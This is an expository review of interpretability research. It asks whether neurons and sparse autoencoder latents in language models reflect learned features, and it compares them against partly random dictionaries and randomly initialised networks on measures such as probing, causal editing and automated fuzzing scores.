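Some earlier comparisons in language models put neurons at a disadvantage. The main comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, used axes of the residual stream instead of MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in research on circuits, the small sets of units that carry out a particular behaviour. Earlier studies had used the output of an MLP block as the neuron baseline, but a weight matrix has mixed the neurons together by then, so the axes no longer correspond to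 individual activation functions.

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They kept a chosen set of units, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the preference for the right verb, C is the model with only the chosen units intact, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. Faithfulness is 0 if the chosen units contribute nothing and 1 if they restore the full preference. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output axes. With an improved method for ranking units, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made neuron circuits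 about as small as SAE circuits.

This tie is on a causal measure and doesn't establish that the 200 neurons are easy to describe. When Arora and colleagues traced how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, the capital of Texas, they found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Some single neurons had clear roles. Changing the strength of one neuron that promotes capital cities could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

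Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compare the interpretability of neurons and learned features more directly. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. The researchers made neurons sparse in the same way by keeping only the strongest ones on each token, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. They used an automated test of how easily a unit's activating examples can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features on the examples that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activations.

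The researchers also compared neurons and learned features by probing. For each concept in a set of labelled texts, they looked for units that separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Neurons matched or beat the features of all eight transcoders they tried. On 1,500 two-word phrases, neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, but the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. A neuron can separate labelled examples almost perfectly and still respond mainly to something else, so the near-perfect AUC is poor evidence that it represents the phrase.

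Other recent work also reduces the advantage of learned features over neurons. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Ye and colleagues found in 2025 that thresholded neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds features from groups of MLP neurons that perform about as well as SAEs on interpretability benchmarks. Training can also make neurons easier to interpret. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applied one search procedure to SAE latents and to the neurons of a weight-sparse transformer, a model trained so that most of its weights are zero. The differences between texts with and without a given category were often ten times larger for the neurons. Descriptions of selected neurons had an average accuracy of 75% on new text, with 12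 of 14 above chance. However, this comparison is between different models, so it provides little evidence about neurons in ordinary ones.

Learned features have therefore kept their lead on scores that cover the whole range of activations, but mostly lost it on top examples and circuit size. Part of the reason may be that many learned features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a transcoder feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of several models, copies account for more than half of all feature activations. The typical copy fires about a third as often as its neuron, so training may have mainly added a stricter threshold in these cases.

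The remaining features are less stable. When the researchers trained two transcoders from different random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 units obtained by counting each neuron's positive and negative signs separately. In one type of transcoder, the encoder vectors of features that were not copies had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, whereas the cosine between two unrelated vectors in this space is typically within about 0.02 of zero. In a second type, most active features moved far from their starting values.

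## Dictionaries with directions or detectors fixed at random

If some learned vectors end training close to their random starting values, an SAE whose vectors must stay close to those values might score almost as well as one that trains freely. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs in which either the decoder or the encoder was wholly or partly random. These are much stronger baselines than Paulo and colleagues' untrained dictionary. On several standard measures, the best of them scored within a few hundredths of a fully trained SAE.

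### Three partly random dictionaries

The three baselines restrict either the decoder vectors, which the latents write, or the encoder vectors, which work as their detectors:

| Baseline | Decoder vectors | Encoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Random, never change | Trained |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Trained, but keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random start | Trained |
| Frozen encoder | Trained | Random, never change |

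In the soft-frozen version, training can turn a decoder vector by up to 37 degrees. If a training step turns it further, the procedure moves it back to the limit. With the frozen encoder, training still sets a threshold for each latent, which controls how rarely the latent fires, but it cannot change the direction the latent responds to.

The study used the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents in Gemma and 131,072 in Llama. All SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens of web text, and the baselines used the same data order and settings as the full SAE. Most of the comparisons involve two designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each latent.

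Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs on four measures that other researchers had treated as evidence of real features. These included explained variance and automated interpretability. They measured automated interpretability by detection on 200 latents from each SAE, with 100 test passages per latent and GPT-4o-mini as both describer and judge.

Sparse probing tests how well a latent identifies a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, the topic of a news story or the language of a text. The procedure picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on that latent alone, and reports the classifier's accuracy. A variant uses the top five latents.

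The causal editing test comes from the RAVEL benchmark. Researchers give the model a statement about Paris and replace some of the latent strengths on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A trained mask selects which latents to replace. A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan, while the language it gives remains French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

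### Scores in Gemma-2-2B

These results are for BatchTopK at layer 12 with L0 = 160, averaged over three training runs. The frozen decoder uses covariance-matched vectors and the other two baselines start from isotropic vectors, as in the paper's main comparisons.

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.570 (67%) | 0.785 (92%) | 0.475 (56%) |
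| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 (87%) | 0.659 (72%) | 0.638 (62%) |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 (85%) | 0.723 (64%) | 0.731 (66%) |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 (25%) | 0.728 (104%) | 0.641 (64%) |

The percentages, which are not in the paper, give each baseline's score as a share of the trained SAE's, after subtracting the score a useless dictionary would get. That score is 0 for explained variance and 0.5 for probing. It is also about 0.5 for causal editing, because an edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others.

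According to the abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each baseline score is the best for that measure, with the probing score coming from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matches trained SAEs on all three measures. The soft-frozen decoder loses more than a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing on single-latent probing, and the frozen decoder loses three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage on causal editing.

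This is a fair way to summarise the results if the claim is that a good score on probing or causal editing doesn't prove an SAE has learned the right directions. One counterexample is enough for each measure, and the two can be different baselines. But the table doesn't show that a trained SAE is no better than a partly random one, because only the trained SAE scores high on all the measures at once.

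Five-latent probing separates the soft-frozen decoder from the trained SAE more clearly than single-latent probing does. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that learned latents complement each other better. This explanation seems plausible, because a concept like "news about business" probably has several parts, and a dictionary that has a separate latent for each part would gain more from a probe that can use five.

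The trained SAEs were also constrained, and 0.721 may not be the best single-latent probing score a trained SAE can reach on this layer of Gemma. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.767 for a BatchTopK dictionary with about 16,000 latents, trained on the same layer after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in all directions. The comparison is loose because the dictionary's size, L0 and training all differ.

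### Other layers and statistical tests

The other layers show smaller gaps in some places and larger ones in others. The following figures are again for BatchTopK at L0 = 160:

| Layer | Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | Explained variance | 0.887 | 0.555 | 0.812 | 0.562 |
| | Probing, one latent | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
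| | Probing, five latents | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.812 |
| | Causal editing | 0.512 | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | Explained variance | 0.805 | 0.426 | 0.699 | 0.424 |
| | Probing, one latent | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.752 | 0.713 |
| | Probing, five latents | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.848 | 0.798 |
| | Causal editing | 0.533 | 0.491 | 0.519 | 0.492 |

There are five baselines, counting both ways of drawing the frozen vectors. Each was compared with a trained SAE for the two designs at three layers, which makes 30 comparisons. The trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30. On single-latent probing and on causal editing, it was significantly ahead in 20 or 21 of the 30. "Match" is therefore a poor description of most of the baselines, even on the measures where they do well.

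In Llama, the soft-frozen decoder was the only baseline that was not significantly worse than the trained SAE on causal editing, and it was not significantly worse on single-latent probing either. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, because each SAE had only three training runs. At layer 12 of Gemma, for example, the soft-frozen decoder's single-latent score is 0.062 lower than the trained SAE's. With standard deviations across runs of 0.035 and 0.026, a real difference of that size would often go undetected.

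The causal editing scores at the two later layers need more careful interpretation because they span a narrow range. One Llama baseline, a JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen decoder, failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained JumpReLU SAE, so only 0.042 separates a dictionary that reconstructs nothing from a fully trained one. A baseline that scores 0.498 reaches 94% of the trained score but closes less than a third of the gap between the failed baseline and the trained SAE.

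The scores near 0.5 at layer 19 of Gemma have the same problem. They show that fully trained SAEs can hardly make clean edits there, so the baselines had little to match. Of the three layers, causal editing is informative only at layer 12, where trained SAEs do make the edits. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, the trained dictionary at that layer changed the intended fact 69% of the time and preserved the others 77% of the time. The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.728 at layer 12 is therefore a real success, and it needs explaining because the dictionary is nearly random.

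### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have learned the model's features. A latent can point exactly along a feature direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space only if that direction lies within 37 degrees of one of the 73,728 random starting vectors. They put the probability of this below 10⁻³¹⁵ for any given feature and conclude that the baseline's performance must come from "vanishingly small adjustments" to its vectors.

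The bound is correct, but it rules out much less than it seems to. The following calculation is not in the paper. Let u be a latent's random start and let t be a feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. Training can move the decoder vector to

$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,t, \qquad v \cdot u = 0.8, \qquad v \cdot t = 0.6$$

This vector has length one, satisfies the constraint, and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The cosines of isotropic random directions with t have a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.021, so 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only 0.09. Almost every start is nearly perpendicular to almost every feature, so each latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature.

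So a soft-frozen latent can't point exactly at a feature, but it can point much closer to it than any random direction does, because 37 degrees is a large turn in high-dimensional space. Most of the vector's squared length (64%) stays random, but this may do little harm because random directions overlap little with anything else in the layer.

Groups of latents can do better than 0.6. If four latents with different random starts all turn towards the same feature and fire together, their random parts partly cancel. The sum of k equally active latents of this kind has a cosine with t of

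$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/k}}$$

For four latents this is 0.83. With 160 active latents per token, a dictionary has room for some groups like this, though each one uses latents that could have represented something else. That might be one reason the soft-frozen decoder does worse on single-latent probing than on causal editing, where the mask can include as many latents as necessary.

The results fit this account better than one in which the adjustments are vanishingly small. At layer 12, a frozen decoder with isotropic vectors has an explained variance of 0.430. Letting the same kind of vectors turn by up to 37 degrees raises it to 0.785, which closes 84% of the gap to the fully trained SAE. The same change closes 84% of the gap at layer 19 and 80% in Llama. The causal editing score at layer 12 rises from 0.562 to 0.728. The two baselines differ only in what the decoder can learn, so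 nearly all of this improvement must come from learning.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder vectors had hardly turned. After 10%, the explained variance was 0.82 and the cosines between the decoder vectors and their starting values were concentrated near 0.8. They describe this as lazy training, in which a network's loss falls a great deal while its weights stay close to their starting values.

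The word "close" needs the same caution here. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.95 with its start can still have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, 15 times the chance spread. When the decoder was frozen at its isotropic starting vectors, the same design reached only 0.457, even after full training. Small turns in the decoder must therefore account for much of the rise to 0.80 in the first 5% of training. These may well be turns towards real features, but the study doesn't settle that, because nobody knows Gemma's true features.

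### Random directions with trained detectors

The frozen decoder is a stricter baseline because its directions stay random. But its encoder is still trained, and the encoder determines when a latent fires. Automated interpretability scores and probing accuracy depend only on when latents fire, so replacing every decoder vector after training would change neither score.

On these two measures, the frozen decoder and the soft-frozen decoder therefore compare one set of trained detectors with another. The results show that detectors can become nearly as interpretable even when training cannot freely adjust the directions they write. This is surprising and useful, but it does not show that random detectors are as interpretable as learned ones. The frozen encoder is the baseline that tests that claim.

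The frozen encoder does considerably worse than the trained SAE. About 30% of its latents had automated interpretability scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. This agrees with the low scores of Paulo and colleagues' untrained dictionary. The frozen encoder's single-latent probing accuracy at layer 12 was 0.638, well above chance (0.5), but some of that margin comes from picking the best of 73,728 latents.

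Korznikov and colleagues also looked through the baselines' best-scoring latents and found some that respond to quite abstract themes. One soft-frozen latent fired on words expressing kindness, and a latent with a random encoder vector fired on the names of sports teams. Like the hand-picked examples in *Feature Visualization*, these show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

The soft-frozen versions of BatchTopK and JumpReLU matched the explained variance of a fully trained SAE with an ordinary ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the design of the first language-model SAEs. Better ways of choosing which latents fire had improved reconstruction about as much as restricting the decoder reduced it. The reconstruction results therefore seem to be weaker evidence against learned directions than against older SAE designs.

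### Recovering known features

Because the features of a real model are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, with strengths that varied moderately around one. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it could in principle have learned all the features exactly. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it, a threshold at which a random dictionary would recover none.

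In the simpler setting, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, because real latents also vary widely in how often they fire. The comparison also included TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, and Matryoshka, which also trains the first part of its dictionary to work on its own.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
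|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three weaker designs explained roughly 0.67 to 0.73 of the variance, although BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features. With varied frequencies, all four designs reached 0.71, so explained variance did not distinguish the design that found about five times as many features as the others.

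The low recovery with varied frequencies understates how much of the activity the SAEs captured. They recovered the most common features, and the stated frequencies imply that the most common 9% account for nearly 60% of all activations. But they missed almost all the rare features, and a safety researcher might care most about rare features, such as one for deception.

The artificial data are also harder to decode than their proportions suggest. With 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, the interference on an inactive feature's score has a standard deviation of about √20/10, or 0.45, while an active feature scores around 1. By this estimate, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will score above 1 on a typical input, so dot products with the true directions would not identify the 20 active ones. For 160 active features out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives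 only about five inactive features above 1. This is only a rough guide, because real features are not random directions of equal strength, but it suggests that failure on the artificial data need not imply failure in Gemma. Still, TopK's 99.9% shows that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because the information was in the data and three popular designs didn't find it.

Treating features as independent is another simplification. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. The benchmark measures recovery by the average cosine between each true feature and the nearest latent. TopK again scored highest, at 0.825 with 100 active latents, and Matryoshka scored lowest, at 0.309 with 20.

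They correctly take this as confirmation that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery. BatchTopK had an explained variance of 0.891 but an average cosine of only 0.489. But the two measures also rise together. Ranking the eight combinations of design and sparsity by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by recovery, except that one pair of neighbours is swapped. On this benchmark, explained variance was therefore a rather good guide to which SAE had found more of the true features, even though it was a bad test of whether an SAE had found them.

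Other experiments with artificial data differ on how bad trained SAEs are. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty reconstructed 64-dimensional data almost perfectly but recovered none of its 256 features. Doubling the amount of training or using other random starts didn't help.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a result more favourable to SAEs. It started a slower dictionary-learning algorithm from the decoder of a trained TopK SAE and compared this with starting from a random dictionary. The initial score for agreement with the true features, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 with the SAE's decoder and 0.30 with the random dictionary. The algorithm needed about 5 rounds to reach 0.94 from the SAE's decoder and about 50 from the random dictionary. In that small problem, the SAE had clearly learned most of what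 there was to learn, although the random start eventually reached the same score.

TopK's advantage is harder to see in real activations. At layer 12 of Gemma, its partly random versions stayed about as close to the fully trained SAE as BatchTopK's did. Either TopK recovers features much less well in a real model, or the four measures can't detect that it recovers them better. The second possibility is more troubling for anyone who relies on the measures.

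### From a verdict on SAEs to a criticism of the measures

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, drew a stronger conclusion than the latest version. Korznikov and colleagues ended its abstract with the claim that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", and in a summary posted with it they called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". They also reported the 9% recovery as a result about SAEs in general, without mentioning TopK.

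In their abstract for ICML 2026, Korznikov and colleagues attribute the low recovery to three of four designs and conclude that current evaluation metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The headline scores are the same as in the first version. They had already named the criticism of the metrics as the main takeaway in the first version's summary, and they wrote in its closing paragraph that the work was not meant as a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm.

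The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a good score isn't enough to show that a fully learned dictionary is correct, since a partly random one can also score well. They don't show that the learned dictionary is wrong, just as one student guessing well on an easy exam doesn't show that the others know nothing.

The latest version also recommends that researchers proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data with the same settings. They should score the baselines on whichever measures they cite as evidence, repeat the runs if possible, and report the gap on each measure instead of a single pass or fail. Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so most groups have enough compute to do this.

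### Later SAEs against a frozen decoder

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied the procedure early on to satellite data in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the lists of numbers that two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, produce for each ten-metre square of land. AlphaEarth's lists have 64 entries, and the main SAEs had 1,024 latents with 16 active per square. The baseline was a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen random decoder.

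Training the decoder greatly improved reconstruction. On AlphaEarth, the trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained and the frozen decoder left 22%. On Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. The frozen decoder still did better on AlphaEarth than the first 16 principal components, which left 30% unexplained, because it could use a different 16 directions for each square. Benson and colleagues note that researchers in sparse coding, the older field that SAEs come from, already knew that random dictionaries work well if the encoder is trained.

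Training did not make the latents more specific by one measure, which counted how many of 20 groups of land types, such as water or cropland, each latent could distinguish from the rest. A typical entry of the raw AlphaEarth lists could distinguish 12 groups. Among the trained SAE's latents, 88% could distinguish at most one, compared with 89% when the decoder was frozen.

Sparse firing explains both numbers. The test required an AUC of at least 0.65. A latent that doesn't fire on most squares can reach this only by firing on at least 30% of a group's squares (or of the squares outside it), since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The average latent fires on only 1.6% of squares, so most latents fail the test for every group. Of the trained latents, 80% were aligned with no group, and a latent that never fired on anything recognisable would count as specific.

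Trained SAEs did slightly better on two other measures. For example, at least one latent could identify 140 land classes in the trained SAE and 129 in the baseline, based on one run of each. In a test of whether SAE latents help detect where a tree-height map is likely to be wrong, an untrained random sparse code helped as much as the SAE on AlphaEarth and about a third as much on Tessera. Benson and colleagues accept the criticism of the measures and recommend reporting interpretability scores alongside this kind of baseline.

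The two kinds of dictionary differ much more in reproducibility. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs from different random starts at one layer of an image network, and repeated this in three settings. For each sampled latent, Li found its partner in another SAE by matching decoder vectors, then ablated the latent and its partner separately. The pair passed if their effects on the network's output differed by at most half the size of the original latent's effect.

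Between 12% and 70% of trained pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

This control could hardly have come out differently. At the layer where the ablation happens, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where c is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, ρ measures how closely the latents' strengths agree across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible r gives 1 − (cρ)². A pass requires a value of at most 0.25, so cρ has to be at least 0.87. The networks in question have 768 dimensions, where the closest of 6,144 random directions has a cosine of about 0.13 with a given latent. The error can't fall much below 0.98, however good the encoder is. (The test itself uses the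 network's output, but Li found that errors at the two places rank pairs similarly.)

Soft-frozen decoders would probably fail for a related reason. If two latents start from perpendicular random vectors and both turn as far as they can towards a feature perpendicular to both vectors, each reaches a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Their cosine with each other is then only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so they would count as different latents although both had partly learned the same feature.

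For a more demanding control in the same study, Li fully trained SAEs, including their decoders, on random activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. In the two settings that included this control, one pair out of 5,120 passed, compared with 41% and 70% of the pairs between SAEs trained on real activations. The agreement between separately trained SAEs must therefore depend on structure in the activations beyond their covariance. That structure could be the network's features or clusters in the images that any reasonable dictionary would pick up.

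## Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights

Separately trained SAEs can agree because of structure in the activations, but some of that structure could come straight from the data rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers can check for this by training an SAE on a network with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and froze part of the SAE, whereas this test trains the whole SAE and randomizes only the network. The network still receives real text, so its activations vary with the text. If an SAE scores as well on this network as on a trained one, the score is not evidence that the SAE found anything the network learned.

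### Scores for trained and randomised Pythia models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions. Two of these versions differ from each other only in their embeddings, the vectors that first represent tokens in the residual stream.

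| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting values, before any training | Pythia's own starting values |
| Noise control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

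The TopK SAEs had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active on each token, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each latent and then took the fuzzing test, using the description to judge whether the right words in a passage were marked. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance.

The three randomised versions scored about as well as the trained models, while the noise control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues publish the full results as curves, but for Pythia-6.9B they also give scores for two randomly sampled latents at each of eight layers. These 16 scores average 0.85 for the trained model, between 0.84 and 0.87 for the three randomised versions, and 0.49 for the noise control. The trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other in explained variance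 than either was to the noise control.

The noise control was almost bound to score low, because its activations contain no information about which tokens are in the text, and so no description of the text could predict them. Its low score shows that the judge was not giving high scores to everything, but it doesn't show how much of a good score comes from training.

The result held when Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs on ten times as much data and when they changed the dictionary size. In Pythia-1B, they also tried a very small SAE with two latents per dimension and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its latents had similar fuzzing scores. Training an SAE on only 1 million tokens lowered the scores, especially in later layers, so the scores are at least somewhat sensitive to the SAE's quality.

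### How many tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents were of different kinds despite their similar scores. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. They took the examples that activate a latent most and worked out the share p_t of its total activation that falls on each token t. The spread is the entropy of these shares:

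$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "vegetables" has a spread of 0. One that fires equally on n tokens has a spread of log n. (The published values seem to be rescaled, since the noise control's latents fire on many different tokens but none exceeds 0.65.)

In trained models, the spread rose with depth. In randomised ones it stayed low, which means that most latents followed one token or a few. The sampled latents from Pythia-6.9B show the same pattern. Each figure below is an average over eight latents, so small differences mean little:

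| Version | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Spread, layers 0–12 | Spread, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the trained model's latents scored lower than those of the randomised versions. Heap and colleagues saw the same decline in their full sample from this model. Someone who relied on fuzzing alone would conclude that the late layers of an untrained network are easier to interpret than those of a trained one.

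Spread alone doesn't identify a trained network either, because the noise control's latents are just as spread out. Those latents fire on all sorts of tokens because their firing follows no pattern in the text. The trained model differs in that some of its latents have both a wide spread and a good description. One latent in layer 16, for example, fires on numbers in European street addresses, with a spread of 0.41 and a fuzzing score of 0.96.

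A latent with a low spread can still be complex. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Such a latent would have a spread near 0, but the network has to use the surrounding text to compute it. The measure therefore misses some of what a trained network has learned.

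### Whether fuzzing favours single-token latents

An obvious reply to Heap and colleagues is that their result reflects the scoring more than it reflects SAEs. A latent that fires on one token is the easiest kind to describe. If the description is "the word 'vegetables'", the judge only has to check whether the marked word is "vegetables". A latent for something more abstract may be at least as informative about the network, but both the describer and the judge are more likely to make mistakes with it.

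Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. When they plotted score against spread for individual latents, the two were negatively correlated in the randomised models, so latents that fired on more tokens tended to have lower-scoring descriptions. The correlation was weaker in the trained model, which also had latents with both high scores and high spread.

Comparing latents with similar spreads shows an effect of training. Among the sampled latents from Pythia-6.9B, nine from the trained model have a spread above 0.4, and their fuzzing scores average 0.80. All 16 latents from the noise control also have a spread above 0.4, but the highest score among them is 0.57. None of the 48 latents from the randomised versions has a spread above 0.4, and the two with the largest spreads score 0.62 and 0.66. The sample is small, but it suggests that fuzzing can detect something about training once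 single-token latents are excluded.

The scores also contain errors. One latent in layer 28 of the fully re-randomised model fires on the letters "thel" in names such as "Ethel" and "Ethelwald". Its description is about organisations or places where people gather, sometimes for children, yet it scored 0.94. In the same layer of the trained model, a latent fires on mentions of the company Procter & Gamble. Its description instead refers to short fragments of words, and it scored 0.71. A person who read the examples would probably rank the Procter & Gamble latent higher.

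The reply explains much of the similarity in scores, but the similarity is still a problem. Researchers have used such average scores as evidence that SAEs reveal what a network has learned, yet a dictionary of token detectors can produce equally good averages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), the version of the study published at ICLR, draws roughly this conclusion. It calls common SAE metrics "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommends random networks as a routine baseline, along with measures of how abstract latents are.

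### Where the sparse structure comes from

An SAE can only find sparse structure if the activations contain some. Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why a random network's activations should. One is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of feature directions, the columns of a matrix D, with strengths z that are mostly zero or small, plus some noise ε. If the layer multiplies this by a weight matrix W, the output is

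$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths are the same, so the output is as sparse as the input. This argument leaves out the activation functions that real layers apply. In a small simulation with three features in two dimensions, the structure remained after the data passed through a random two-layer network with a ReLU.

The other explanation is that random layers add sparse structure. To test it, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed the data through a random two-layer network. They did the same with normally distributed data that had no such features. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs and compared how sparse the codes were at a given explained variance. The codes were much sparser for the inputs built from features than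 for the normally distributed inputs. The difference was small for the outputs, which suggests that a random network produces fairly sparse outputs whatever it receives. Real word vectors also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random network.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in Pythia. Both could contribute to the explained variance, but the first seems much more important for the fuzzing scores, because a latent can only have an accurate description if it depends on the text in some regular way. The low token spread in random networks also supports the first explanation, since it shows that most latents respond to something already present in the input.

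Token identity is also unusually easy for an SAE to find. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the residual stream of the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 4,096 dimensions, so the embeddings cannot all be perpendicular. But each position in the text starts from exactly one embedding, which is superposition with a single active feature. An SAE with 64 latents per dimension has 262,144 latents in this model, or about five for every token. In Pythia-70M, which has a 512-dimensional stream, it has 32,768, fewer than one per token. This difference may explain why fuzzing scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control.

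### Random networks in one-layer and board-game models

Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a random network in 2023, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and randomised it by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the distribution of the weights the same. Many of the latents fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens does alone.

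This agrees with what Heap and colleagues found about the latents of a random network. The two studies differ mainly in what they count as success. Bricken and colleagues read the latents and looked for something beyond single tokens, while Heap and colleagues averaged a score that gives single-token latents full credit. However, Bricken and colleagues read the latents informally, knowing which network they came from, and report no scores for the comparison.

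Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, evaluated dictionaries without relying on anyone's interpretation of the latents. They used two models, one trained to continue records of chess games and the other records of Othello games, because the correct features are known for board games. The records list only the moves, so a model has to infer the position from the moves so far to represent a fact such as "there is a knight on f3". A latent that only follows the current token cannot represent such facts.

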